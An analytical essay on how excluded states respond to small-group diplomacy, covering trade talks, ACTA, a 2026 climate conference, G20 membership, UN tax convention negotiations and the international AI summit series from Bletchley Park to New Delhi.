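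In late 1999 the WTO's 135 members met in Seattle to launch a new round of trade negotiations. The chair, US Trade Representative Charlene Barshefsky, set up working groups open to all members but warned that she would turn to a more exclusive process if they didn't produce results, which she then did. On 2 December African ministers complained that the proceedings lacked transparency and said they could not join a consensus under these conditions. Latin American and Caribbean ministers issued a similar warning. The conference ended the next day without an agreement.

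The excluded countries had threatened a veto but never had to use it, because the green room produced no deal. The United States and the EU still disagreed sharply over farm subsidies. Ministers had arrived with a long draft full of unresolved passages and had lost much of the first day to street protests. President Clinton then told a newspaper that trade agreements should eventually allow sanctions over labour standards, which alarmed many developing countries inside and outside the green room.

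The WTO's 1996 conference in Singapore is also evidence against exclusion as the main cause. About 30 delegations did much of the bargaining there too. Ministers who were left out complained but accepted the result.

Members discussed reform in 2000 and kept both consensus and small meetings. They broadly agreed that organisers should tell everyone when a small meeting was taking place, hear the views of members with an interest in the subject, and report back promptly. They also broadly agreed that nobody should assume a country in the room spoke for another unless the two had arranged it. Blocs of poorer countries increasingly sent coordinators to the green room. In 2001 the members launched the new round in Doha.

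The changes addressed the complaint about procedure but did not make agreement much easier. In July 2008 the talks in Geneva narrowed to seven participants: Australia, Brazil, China, the EU, India, Japan and the United States. The talks failed mainly because two of the seven, India and the United States, could not agree on how far developing countries could raise tariffs to protect farmers from a surge in imports.

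### Who sank the investment agreement

Campaigners often cite the Multilateral Agreement on Investment as a deal that failed because rich countries wrote it alone. The OECD's members, 29 by the end, negotiated it from 1995 to 1998. It would have protected foreign investors and let them bring claims against governments. The negotiators meant to open it to other countries later. Developing countries would then have had to accept finished rules or look unattractive to investors.

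But they had no vote at the OECD and could not stop it. The members disagreed among themselves. France and Canada wanted to exempt film, music and other cultural industries. The EU objected to American penalties on foreign companies that did business in Cuba, and wanted its own members to be free to treat one another better than outsiders. Governments also asked for so many exceptions that business groups began to lose interest.

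Activists published a leaked draft in 1997, and hundreds of organisations campaigned against it. The negotiators paused in April 1998. That October the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, withdrew France from the talks, which ended in December. Jospin was mostly worried about sovereignty, but also argued that new negotiations should include developing countries. Excluding those countries therefore gave France one more reason to leave, though its other reasons were enough.

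What happened next is better evidence of what outsiders can do. The EU and Japan pressed for investment rules at the WTO, where developing countries had a veto. Many of these countries refused to negotiate on the subject at the 2003 conference, and in 2004 the members dropped it from the round. Much the same states had objected to much the same idea before, when they had no veto.

### The anti-counterfeiting agreement and the European Parliament

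The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on enforcing copyright, trademarks and other intellectual property. The United States, the EU, Japan and eight other countries negotiated it between 2008 and 2010, outside the WTO and the UN's intellectual property agency. China and India criticised it at the WTO in 2010 but could not stop it.

Eight countries signed in October 2011, and the EU and 22 of its member states followed in January 2012. Large protests then broke out in Poland and spread across Europe, mostly over fears of internet surveillance and censorship. Several governments suspended ratification. On 4 July 2012 the European Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

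ACTA needed only six ratifications to take effect, so the other signatories could have gone ahead without the EU, but only Japan ratified it. The European Parliament's vote against the agreement was decisive more because of its political effect than its legal force.

Exclusion did contribute here, but the excluded party that mattered was the European Parliament rather than any foreign government. Negotiators had kept drafts secret from the public for almost two years, and members of the Parliament had complained about it. Since December 2009 the Parliament had also had the power to reject such treaties, so the negotiators were withholding their text from a body whose consent they would need. It is hard to say how much the secrecy hurt the treaty's chances, because opponents also disliked the treaty's vague wording, and releasing drafts earlier might only have started the protests sooner.

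Even if ACTA had taken effect, it would not have bound its main target, China, which was the largest source of the counterfeit goods that customs officers were seizing but was not a party to the agreement.

### Antalya, November 2026

The UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without adopting its main text, the "Antalya Pact". The Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports that no climate conference since Copenhagen had failed to adopt its overall political decision. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, had drafted the Antalya text after consulting the parties, whereas the Copenhagen agreement was a surprise presented by 26 leaders.

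The dispute was about fossil fuels. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the draft did not explicitly mention fossil fuels but kept references to carbon capture and storage, which opponents feared would justify continued production. The EU, the United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft.

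Some countries complained of exclusion. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the presidency had not consulted several groups of developing countries since 19 November, which led to speculation that it was talking only to rich ones. Their account relies on unnamed sources and is hostile to the EU. In this account, the pact failed because the EU vetoed it, not because countries were excluded. The EU had good access to the drafters, and had met the presidency the evening before the closing session to say what it would reject. In that session, many developing countries, including many that had complained of exclusion, said they were willing to adopt the pact despite its flaws.

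Adding the words the EU wanted would not have solved the problem either, because Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted stronger language on fossil fuels. They also objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Some countries were ready to veto the text with those words and others were ready to veto it without them, so no procedure could have produced a consensus unless one side gave way.

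It is unclear which side had the majority. The Hindustan Times reports that more than 130 countries wanted the text to include the transition away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the EU's proposal to include a roadmap for it. Fewer than 200 countries take part in the talks, so either the two counts concern different wording or some countries appear in both. A vote would have settled this, but the parties still had no rule for voting. They also postponed their unfinished talks on how the UN climate process should make decisions until the next conference.

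The conference did adopt decisions on many other subjects. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries signed up to a goal of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and coalitions promoting plans to move away from fossil fuels grew. In this case, the small groups seem to result from deadlock in the universal body more than they cause it.

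### Whose consent, and whose cooperation

Exclusion does the most harm where the excluded can block a text or must help to carry it out.

| Text | Could states outside the drafting group block it? | Who stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Yes | A few states, from inside and outside the group |
| Seattle trade round, 1999 | Yes | Mainly disagreement before any final text existed |
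| Investment agreement, 1998 | No | France, after disputes among the members |
| ACTA, 2012 | No | The European Parliament, then signatories that did not ratify |
| Antalya Pact, 2026 | Yes | The EU, the United Kingdom, Panama and others |

A state may have the power to block a deal or be needed to carry it out, but not both. Bolivia and Nicaragua could stop the Copenhagen Accord from becoming a UN decision, but they produce a tiny share of the world's emissions. The countries that produce most of the world's emissions had agreed to the Accord or soon joined it, so its pledges went ahead without formal approval. China could not stop ACTA, but the treaty could do little about counterfeiting without China.

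These are only five cases, and failures are easier to find than the many times a small group wrote a compromise that everyone else accepted. The pattern also doesn't measure resentment that never affects a vote.

The four objectors who blocked adoption of the deal in Copenhagen could not have done so in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. But if an outvoted government has a dangerous AI model and the hardware to run it, the other countries still need its cooperation.

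## What excluded states do: ask for a seat, move the subject, or wait

Bolivia and Nicaragua could block the Copenhagen Accord because the states that drafted it needed the UN climate conference to adopt it. Small groups often don't need outsiders' consent, in which case excluded states can ask for a seat, ask the group to consult them, move the subject to a body where they have more votes (forum shifting), set up a rival body, or accept the result.

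Market size affects which of these responses a state can manage. A group that sets rules for finance or trade has a reason to admit a large economy, because the rules work less well without it. Small states have little to offer individually, but each has one vote in the UN General Assembly, as the United States does. The 54 African states hold 28% of the votes and would need 43 allies for a majority if all 193 members voted.

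A state that wants a seat also needs support inside the group, because the G20 has no admission procedure and its members have to agree to admit it. Finally, a state can wait if it loses little by staying out, but one that loses investment or trade may have to accept the group's rules while it looks for an alternative.

Founding a rival body takes the most money. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, and it opened in 2016 with $100 billion in capital and 57 founding members. The United Kingdom and Germany were among them, although the United States had urged its allies to stay out. China already had a seat in the G20 and the World Bank but wanted more influence. China's new AI organisation is another example of a rival body, but few states could pay for something similar.

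States can also combine these responses. Within about seven years, African states joined the OECD's tax talks, took tax to the UN and got a seat in the G20.

### Asking the G20 for a seat

In 2009 Singapore brought together about 30 small and medium-sized UN members, including Switzerland, Qatar, Rwanda and Jamaica, as the Global Governance Group, or 3G. Some of them had just experienced the pressure the G20 could put on non-members. On the day of the G20's London summit that April, the OECD published a list of countries that had promised to share tax information but had not yet done enough to keep that promise. Singapore and Switzerland were both on the list.

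In a paper sent to the UN in March 2010, the 3G asked the G20 to consult other countries before its summits, include non-members in discussions of subjects that concerned them, and make the UN Secretary-General a regular participant. It did not ask the G20 to disband.

The G20 met some of these requests. In Seoul in November 2010, its leaders agreed to invite up to five non-members to each summit, including at least two from Africa. South Korea invited Singapore that year, and later hosts invited it to most summits. The UN Secretary-General also attended regularly.

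But these were customs that each host could ignore. India invited nine guest countries in 2023, well over the limit. The United States has invited thirteen to the Miami summit of December 2026, none of them African, according to Mereja, and it has not invited the Secretary-General. So the 3G's two clearest gains, African guests and a place for the UN, lasted about sixteen years and ended without a vote.

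In 2011, the political scientist Andrew Cooper found that the G20's critics in different regions mostly wanted inclusion rather than abolition. Støre, the Norwegian foreign minister, was one such critic, as he also suggested that the Nordic countries share a G20 seat. If Cooper is right, complaints about a small group can be a way of bargaining for entry, and they may fade once the critic gets in. But governments that reject such groups on principle are less likely to ask for a seat, so a study of requests for inclusion would tend to miss them.

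The African Union asked for full membership in the G20 and got it. It had attended summits as a guest for years before Macky Sall, Senegal's president and the union's chair in 2022, pressed for a permanent seat. President Biden supported the request that December, Prime Minister Modi of India formally proposed membership in 2023, and the G20 admitted the union at its New Delhi summit that September.

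The African Union had advantages that the 3G lacked. The union represents 55 states and already had an organisation that could take the seat. The United States, China and India were all competing for African support, and no existing member had to give up its place for the union to join.

The African Union's G20 seat has helped it less when the host had other priorities. Mereja reports that G20 finance ministers endorsed a framework covering African debt, the cost of capital and cross-border infrastructure under South Africa's presidency in 2025, and that the United States dropped most of this agenda when it took over as host the next year. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, found little pushback from the African Union. When finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, in 2026, the union backed their entire statement, while China withheld support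 from four paragraphs.

The union may have bargained harder in private. Its envoy met the American envoy in October to discuss the draft declaration for Miami, but it has not published what it asked for. It also needs a position that 55 governments can accept, while other members have to consult only their own.

### The UN's 2009 conference on the financial crisis

While the 3G wanted a link between the G20 and the UN, others wanted the UN to take over from the G20. Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann, a former foreign minister of Nicaragua who was then president of the General Assembly, argued that the "G192", meaning all the UN's members at the time, should decide how to respond to the financial crisis. A commission he appointed, led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, proposed a new economic council at the UN.

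The UN held its conference in New York in late June 2009, and no G7 leader attended. The members adopted a declaration by consensus, which called for reform of the financial system and led to a working group, but they did not create the council or provide substantial money. The United States then said it did not read the text as giving the UN a formal role in decisions about international financial institutions. That September in Pittsburgh, the G20's leaders named their group the premier forum for their economic cooperation.

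The conference was badly placed to compete with the G20. The G20 had announced its $1.1 trillion programme in April, and a country short of foreign currency in June needed a loan more than a new council. Brazil, China and India could have led a campaign to move the subject to the UN, but they had just gained seats at the G20 leaders' summits. Because d'Escoto's supporters wanted consensus, the United States and the EU could remove any proposal they disliked.

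The UN failed to gain authority over international finance, but it didn't lose any, since it had little before 2008. The G20 probably made gaining it harder by giving the largest developing countries a better option, but the Americans would have opposed the council even without the G20.

### How tax reached the UN

Tax is the clearest case of excluded states moving a subject. In the taz interview *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*, Lyla Latif, a lawyer who teaches at the University of Nairobi, traces the dispute to the 1920s, when the League of Nations discussed how countries should divide the right to tax international business. Most of today's developing countries were then colonies, so almost all the participants came from Europe or the United States. They gave priority to the country where a company is resident over the country where it does business. The OECD took the lead in the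 1960s, and its model treaty kept that emphasis.

Under that model, a country can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there. An online company can therefore have millions of customers in Nigeria and owe no tax on its profits there.

In 2013 the G20 backed an OECD project to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. OECD and G20 members agreed on the main standards in 2015. The next year they opened the talks to everyone else through a group called the Inclusive Framework, but countries that joined had to commit to standards the others had already written.

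Membership grew from about 80 countries to more than 140. Some members were the reluctant joiners that Gruber describes. From 2017 the EU considered a country's refusal to commit to the standards when drawing up its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, so staying out could damage a country's reputation with investors.

The Inclusive Framework decides by consensus, and the OECD describes its members as taking part on an equal footing. Logan Wort, who used to run the African Tax Administration Forum, calls it a body "where we had a seat and no vote" (quoted in Fabricius, 2026, *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax*). Events in October 2021 support his view. That month, 136 of the 140 members backed a deal that would let countries tax some of the profits the largest multinationals made from customers there, and would set a minimum tax rate of 15%. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri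 Lanka refused, but the rest went ahead, whereas a handful of objectors had been able to stop the Copenhagen conference from adopting the Accord.

In 2015, at a conference on development finance in Addis Ababa, developing countries had already asked for a UN tax body made up of governments. Rich countries refused, and because the conference worked by consensus, their refusal blocked the proposal. The shared grievance already existed then, so it can't explain the later success by itself. The difference was that African states took the subject to the General Assembly, where they could win a vote.

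Nigeria, which had refused the OECD deal, submitted the African proposal in 2022, according to ICIJ's *UN votes to adopt roadmap for global tax convention* (2024). The General Assembly agreed that year to start discussions. The votes began in 2023, when the African Group asked for a binding treaty:

| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Economic committee of the General Assembly | Work towards a tax convention | 125 | 48 | 9 |
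| August 2024 | Drafting committee | Approve the terms for the talks | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| November 2024 | Economic committee | Keep the paragraph adopting those terms | 119 | 48 | 5 |
| November 2024 | Economic committee | Approve the whole resolution | 125 | 9 | 46 |
| December 2024 | General Assembly | Adopt the whole resolution | 119 | 9 | 43 |

The United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation* records the 2023 debate. South Africa's delegate blamed the "monopoly that rich country clubs have held over international tax rule-making". The United States replied that the UN talks would duplicate and undermine the OECD's. Switzerland warned that countries would not widely apply rules adopted by a simple majority. The United Kingdom proposed asking for a "framework" instead of a "framework convention", so that the result need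 not be a treaty. The committee rejected the proposal by 107 votes to 55.

Between 2023 and 2024 the number of countries voting against fell from 48 to 9, but many countries still disliked the terms. The United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* shows that 48 countries voted to remove the paragraph adopting the terms just before the 2024 vote on the whole resolution. Most of them then abstained on the full text. They evidently saw little point in voting against talks that were going to happen anyway, and in which they would want a say.

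The outcome depends heavily on the decision rule. In February 2025 the negotiators agreed to let a simple majority adopt the convention but to require two-thirds for its protocols, which are separate agreements with more detailed rules, according to PwC's *UN kicks off negotiations on international tax cooperation; US withdraws* (2025). If abstentions don't count, 125 supporters could pass a protocol against 48 opponents, who would need 15 more votes to block it. But the African side's 107 votes against the British amendment were just short of two-thirds of the votes cast. A protocol with strong obligations could therefore fail even if a clear majority wants it.

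### Talks without the United States

The United States walked out on 3 February 2025, the first day of the organisational session. In *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*, Shrier (2025) called the convention's goals "unwelcome overreach", objected to the move away from consensus and invited other countries to join the United States in opposing the result.

A year later no other country had left, according to Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*. Eurodad campaigns for the convention, but other accounts also show European states and Japan still negotiating over the text. Eurodad's tax coordinator, Tove Maria Ryding, welcomed the American absence because it could allow a more ambitious treaty. She argued that American companies would have to follow the rules of any country where they wanted to do business.

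Ryding is right that the United States can't veto another country's tax law, but it can make the law expensive. In June 2025 Canada abandoned its tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Many African countries are in a weaker position than Canada. ICIJ's *Trump pulled the U.S. out of global tax agreements and negotiations* (2025) reports that officials in India, a much larger market, also questioned whether it was worth joining tax agreements that the United States did not support.

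The United States had rejected the OECD deal a few weeks before it left the UN talks. The G7 agreed in June 2025 to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the main rules of the minimum tax, and the Inclusive Framework accepted this in January 2026. IPS Journal's *It’s time to settle up* argues that the exemption leaves the reform largely ineffective. The exemption also gave the African Group more evidence for its complaint, because seven governments had agreed to it in principle before more than a hundred others approved it.

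By August 2026 the UN negotiators had drafts of the convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) described that month's session as a procedural gain without a breakthrough on substance. Another round opened in Nairobi on 30 November and was due to end on 10 December. Three more sessions should follow in the first half of 2027, before a General Assembly vote in September, according to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*.

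The most important dispute is over which connections to a country let it tax a company. The draft lists several, such as having users, earning revenue or creating value there. The African Group wants any one of them to be enough. Tax Justice Network Africa's *Updates from the Fifth Session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2026) reports that Germany does not want the convention to create new rules on this, and that Italy and Austria would leave the details to a protocol. Since a protocol needs a two-thirds majority, leaving the details to one would make strong rules harder to pass.

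Negotiators also disagree about how binding the text should be. Another article would have countries "explore" joint approaches to taxing very rich people. In Nairobi, Sierra Leone's delegate said this would ensure only "effective discussion about taxation", according to the Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page the campaign group updates during the talks.

Even a strong convention might not change how much tax a country can collect. Suppose an existing treaty lets Kenya tax a French company only if the company has a fixed base in Kenya. If both countries ratified a convention that overrode this treaty, Kenya could tax the company's Kenyan sales even if it had no fixed base there. If France refused to ratify, the old treaty would still apply. Kenya could cancel it, but might then lose French investment. The EU wants obligations under existing treaties to stand unless the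 parties agree otherwise. Wort wants conflicting treaties to change automatically, because African countries have little bargaining power if they must renegotiate each one.

The African Group also wants ratifying countries to decide later questions by simple majority, according to *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions* (Pinner, 2026). Without majority voting, Wort expects OECD countries to block decisions by insisting on consensus, as a few countries still can in the UN climate talks.

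Excluding states from the OECD's decisions has already strengthened the UN by giving it a mandate, a negotiating committee and the attention of nearly every finance ministry. The UN's effectiveness is much less certain. If developing countries apply one set of tax rules and rich countries another, two governments may tax the same profits, or companies may exploit the gaps between the systems.

### South Africa and the Miami summit

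South Africa was a founding member of the G20, so its exclusion in 2026 took away a place it already had. The quarrel began in 2025, and that November the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, citing discredited claims that South Africa persecutes its white Afrikaner minority. The other members adopted a declaration anyway, though Argentina also opposed it (Los Angeles Times, *As G-20 summit in South Africa ends, U.S. absence looms large*, 2025). At the last minute the White House offered to send an embassy official to receive the G20 presidency. South Africa considered this an insult to its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, and refused.

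American officials then left South Africa out of the whole year's work. The Tribune's *US holds first G20 Sherpa meeting without South Africa* lists all nineteen other members as participants in the first planning meeting, in December 2025, along with Poland as a guest. In April 2026 the United States did not accredit South Africa's finance minister for a meeting of G20 finance chiefs.

South Africa chose to wait. Ramaphosa said that the country would not organise a boycott, according to Modern Ghana. A spokesman, Vincent Magwenya, argued that a wasted year and a broken G20 would help nobody, according to Vanguard's *South Africa will 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025). Waiting makes sense for a state that expects to return when the British presidency begins, because destroying the group would also have destroyed the seat it wanted back. South Africa was also trying to persuade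 the United States to lift a 30% tariff, and a public campaign against the summit was unlikely to help.

Other members protested but kept attending. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chair of the African Union's commission, condemned South Africa's exclusion in April and promised to work with the United Kingdom to prevent a repeat. In October, Chancellor Merz of Germany called on the United States to invite South Africa. Arab News' *G20 foreign ministers to end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* reports that participants at that month's meeting named the exclusion among the group's disagreements.

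European diplomats reacted more forcefully to Russia's presence at the same meeting. They threatened to boycott the group photograph or walk out of it, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio cancelled it. But South Africa had not asked anyone to boycott meetings on its behalf, so the milder protests over its exclusion don't prove that other governments cared little.

The Atlanta meeting ended with a chairman's statement instead of a joint text, but South Africa's absence was not the cause. Diplomats said they had long planned to do without a joint text because of disputes over Ukraine, the war with Iran, American tariffs and the South China Sea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026).

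Comparing the two presidencies doesn't isolate the effect either. South Africa chaired about 130 official meetings in 2025, 25 of them for ministers, while the American calendar for 2026 lists five ministerial meetings. The United States cut the agenda, dropped development topics and removed a member in the same year, so any change in results could have several causes.

As of 5 December 2026, the Miami summit was due on 14 and 15 December. A White House official told The National that the United States had not invited the head of any international organisation because these bodies are not G20 members (*IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, 2026). The thirteen guest countries aren't members either. The previous year, South Africa invited the UN Secretary-General and the heads of the World Health Organization, the WTO and several development banks.

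For the IMF and World Bank, this breaks a long practice. Their heads attended the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, where officials do more of the detailed work, so contact continues at that level. Britain privately plans to invite both organisations to its own summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). If it does, they will have missed one leaders' meeting. But they will also have learned, as the IMF's managing director did in the old Group of Five, that they can attend a small group's meetings only as long as the host wants them there.

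*The US G20 Presidency*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), warns that banning a member sets a precedent for later hosts. The ban also disrupts the "troika", in which the previous, current and next presidencies coordinate to keep the agenda steady. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?* raises the same concern but argues that the British presidency could restore continuity. Britain's guest list will be better evidence of whether later hosts follow the precedent than anything that happens in Miami.

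### What outsiders could use

| Response | Result | Effect on the universal body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for consultation: Global Governance Group, from 2009 | Guest invitations, but no permanent seat | The UN Secretary-General attended summits until the 2026 host stopped the invitations |
| Ask for admission: African Union, 2023 | A permanent seat | No clear effect on the UN |
| Move finance to the UN: conference of June 2009 | A declaration and a working group | The UN gained no new authority, and the G20 kept the subject |
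| Move tax to the UN: African Group, from 2022 | Formal treaty talks, with a vote due in 2027 | The UN gained a mandate, but the United States left the talks |
| Wait: South Africa, 2026 | It expects to return under the British presidency | No clear effect on the UN |

The UN got further on tax than on finance partly because excluded states already controlled more of what they needed. In 2009 they needed money that the G20 countries had. On tax, they wanted wider rights to tax business in their own countries, and they already had their own tax authorities and laws. They could also wait several years for a treaty, which a country in a financial crisis could not do.

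AI has elements of both. Governments that want to regulate how companies use AI in their own countries can pass laws and agree on common rules, much as they can in tax. A UN majority could help them even if the United States stayed away. But governments that want computing power, or a say in how companies train the most capable models, need something that a few countries control, and winning a UN vote would not give it to them.

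## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments that want a say in how companies train the most capable AI models have mainly met those companies, and the countries where they are based, at a series of AI summits with a different host each time. The series began with 28 countries at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 100 sent delegates to New Delhi in 2026. Few small-group forums have expanded so quickly, so the series gives some idea of how adding participants affects the results.

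| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited | 28 countries (with the host) and the EU, plus companies and researchers | Nearly the same list | More than 100 countries took part | More than 100 countries took part, and the public could attend |
| People present | About 100 | Fewer than at Bletchley; leaders met online | Over 1,000 | 600,000 recorded |
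| Signed | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 86 countries and two international organisations |
| Took part but did not sign | New Zealand, until October 2024 | China | The United States and the United Kingdom | Neither the United States nor China: both signed |
| Produced | A declaration on frontier risks, a scientific report and the first AI safety institutes | A plan to link the institutes, a plan to define severe risks, and company promises | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and an energy observatory | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits, voluntary initiatives and more company promises |

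The number of signatories at the later summits depends on when they were counted. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries at the close of the Paris meeting, Climate Action counted 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories of all kinds, including the Vatican. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries in New Delhi. A month later, *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) put the number above 90, just under half of the UN's members.

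Attendance figures exaggerate how much the summit series has opened up. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Bletchley summit, limited it to about 100 people because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at the New Delhi summit at 600,000. Attendance grew about 6,000-fold, while the number of signatories only tripled. Most of the 600,000 came to a conference and trade fair and were not involved in the declaration.

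### China in the room but not on the list

On the first day at Bletchley Park, China and the United States both signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The next day, a smaller group of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore, the EU and ten AI developers produced a second text. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that new models undergo external testing before and after release. They also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where companies would deploy the models.

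China is not on the list for that second text, but its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended a meeting that day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Chinese ministry announced his attendance afterwards, and that Britain had neither listed China among the "like-minded" participants nor included Wu in the official photograph. VOA reported at the time that China took no part in the second day. The record of attendance therefore depended on what the host chose to publish.

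The Seoul organisers again invited China to only part of the summit, the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three government texts, and China signed none of them. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley Park, did not sign the ministers' statement either, but Mexico and New Zealand did. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese officials joined the discussion but does not explain why China did not sign.

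Some countries also signed without attending the ministers' session. The Asia Business Daily counted 19 countries there, including China, which did not sign. By that count, at most 18 of the 27 signatories attended.

China later signed in Paris and New Delhi, and the United States signed at every summit except Paris. Both signed the main text at Bletchley Park, with 28 countries, and in New Delhi, with about three times as many, so the number of other countries doesn't seem to have determined whether they signed.

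### The safety report and the safety institutes

The International AI Safety Report, which reviews what scientists know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, is one of two products of the early summits that have outlasted them. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain launched it at Bletchley Park under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out for Seoul and the first full edition just before Paris. According to the Policy Innovation Lab (2025), 96 experts worked on the full edition. Thirty countries, including China, named people to its advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN.

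The report has since lost some political support. The organisers gave it a back room in Paris, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence research institute. The United States did not support the second edition, published in February 2026, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026).

But the work has also reached the UN, where Bengio now co-chairs the new scientific panel on AI. Participants at a meeting that Brookings co-organised in July 2026 thought the two reports had converged on much the same list of risks. A small group may therefore have helped a universal body by first testing the format and building a circle of experts. The UN might have created its panel anyway, since its own advisory body had recommended one in 2024.

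The other product is the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and research their risks. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU from the leaders' session announced that they would build it. TelecomTV's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* describes plans to share information about models' abilities and risks and to monitor incidents. By early 2025 the network included Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European AI Office, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025).

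Kenya joined the network even though it had no seat at the leaders' session. China is not a member and has its own AI safety association, with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai. Velasco and colleagues warned that China and others might feel excluded and withdraw if the summits relied heavily on the network.

The word "safety" has since gone out of favour. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Testing has continued under the new names. The American centre agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

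Each of those agreements is between one government and one company. Outsiders benefit if the tests lead a company to fix a model, but not if the American government keeps a finding to itself, such as a weakness that also exists in models already running in Nairobi or Lima. The Bletchley plan to share results would have helped, but it let each government decide what was safe to share.

### Did a longer guest list make promises vaguer?

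After Seoul, the promises became vaguer. The ministers in Seoul had agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. They also named abilities that could pose such risks, including helping people make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.

The Paris statement instead listed broad priorities, such as open and ethical AI, innovation without market concentration, and sustainability. RUSI's article calls a leaked version "bereft of firm commitments". Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi declaration either, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity.

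The guest list grew over the same period, but that growth was not necessarily the cause. The texts became more specific between Bletchley Park and Seoul, while the number of signatories barely changed. The Bletchley Declaration promised research, risk-based policies and another meeting in 2024, but nothing as definite as the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul.

Comparing the two days at Bletchley Park is more informative, because the host, the subject and the American government were the same on both. The ten countries on the second day went further than the 28 on the first. But according to VOA, Britain had picked the ten for their "shared values", and they may have agreed more easily because they were allies. Their text also dealt with testing models that companies develop in the signatories' own countries, a promise that would have meant little from Rwanda or Chile, which had no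 frontier developers.

The summits' agenda broadened before their guest list grew. In May 2024, French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their summit. The Seoul summit had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda without inviting more countries. A meeting about jobs, energy and investment concerns far more governments than one about frontier models, so the broader agenda probably led to the longer guest list, not the reverse.

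President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and Vice President Vance said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. RUSI's article cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on a statement with no mention of existential risk, AI's effects on the environment, or the United Nations. The United States then refused to sign anyway, as did the United Kingdom, which complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

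Both countries had been in the group of ten at Bletchley Park and Seoul. A Paris summit of only those ten would still have included the two governments that refused.

The hundred or so delegations also had little opportunity to weaken the statement once they arrived. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to member governments dated 7 February, contains the text "to be adopted" in Paris three days later. France may have consulted many countries before then, but the size of the meeting itself can't explain the text's content.

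The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, although the same administration was in office and both summits had long guest lists. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global structures for governing AI. This fits Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, under which organisers who want a reluctant power's signature have to write a text it can accept, however many others sign.

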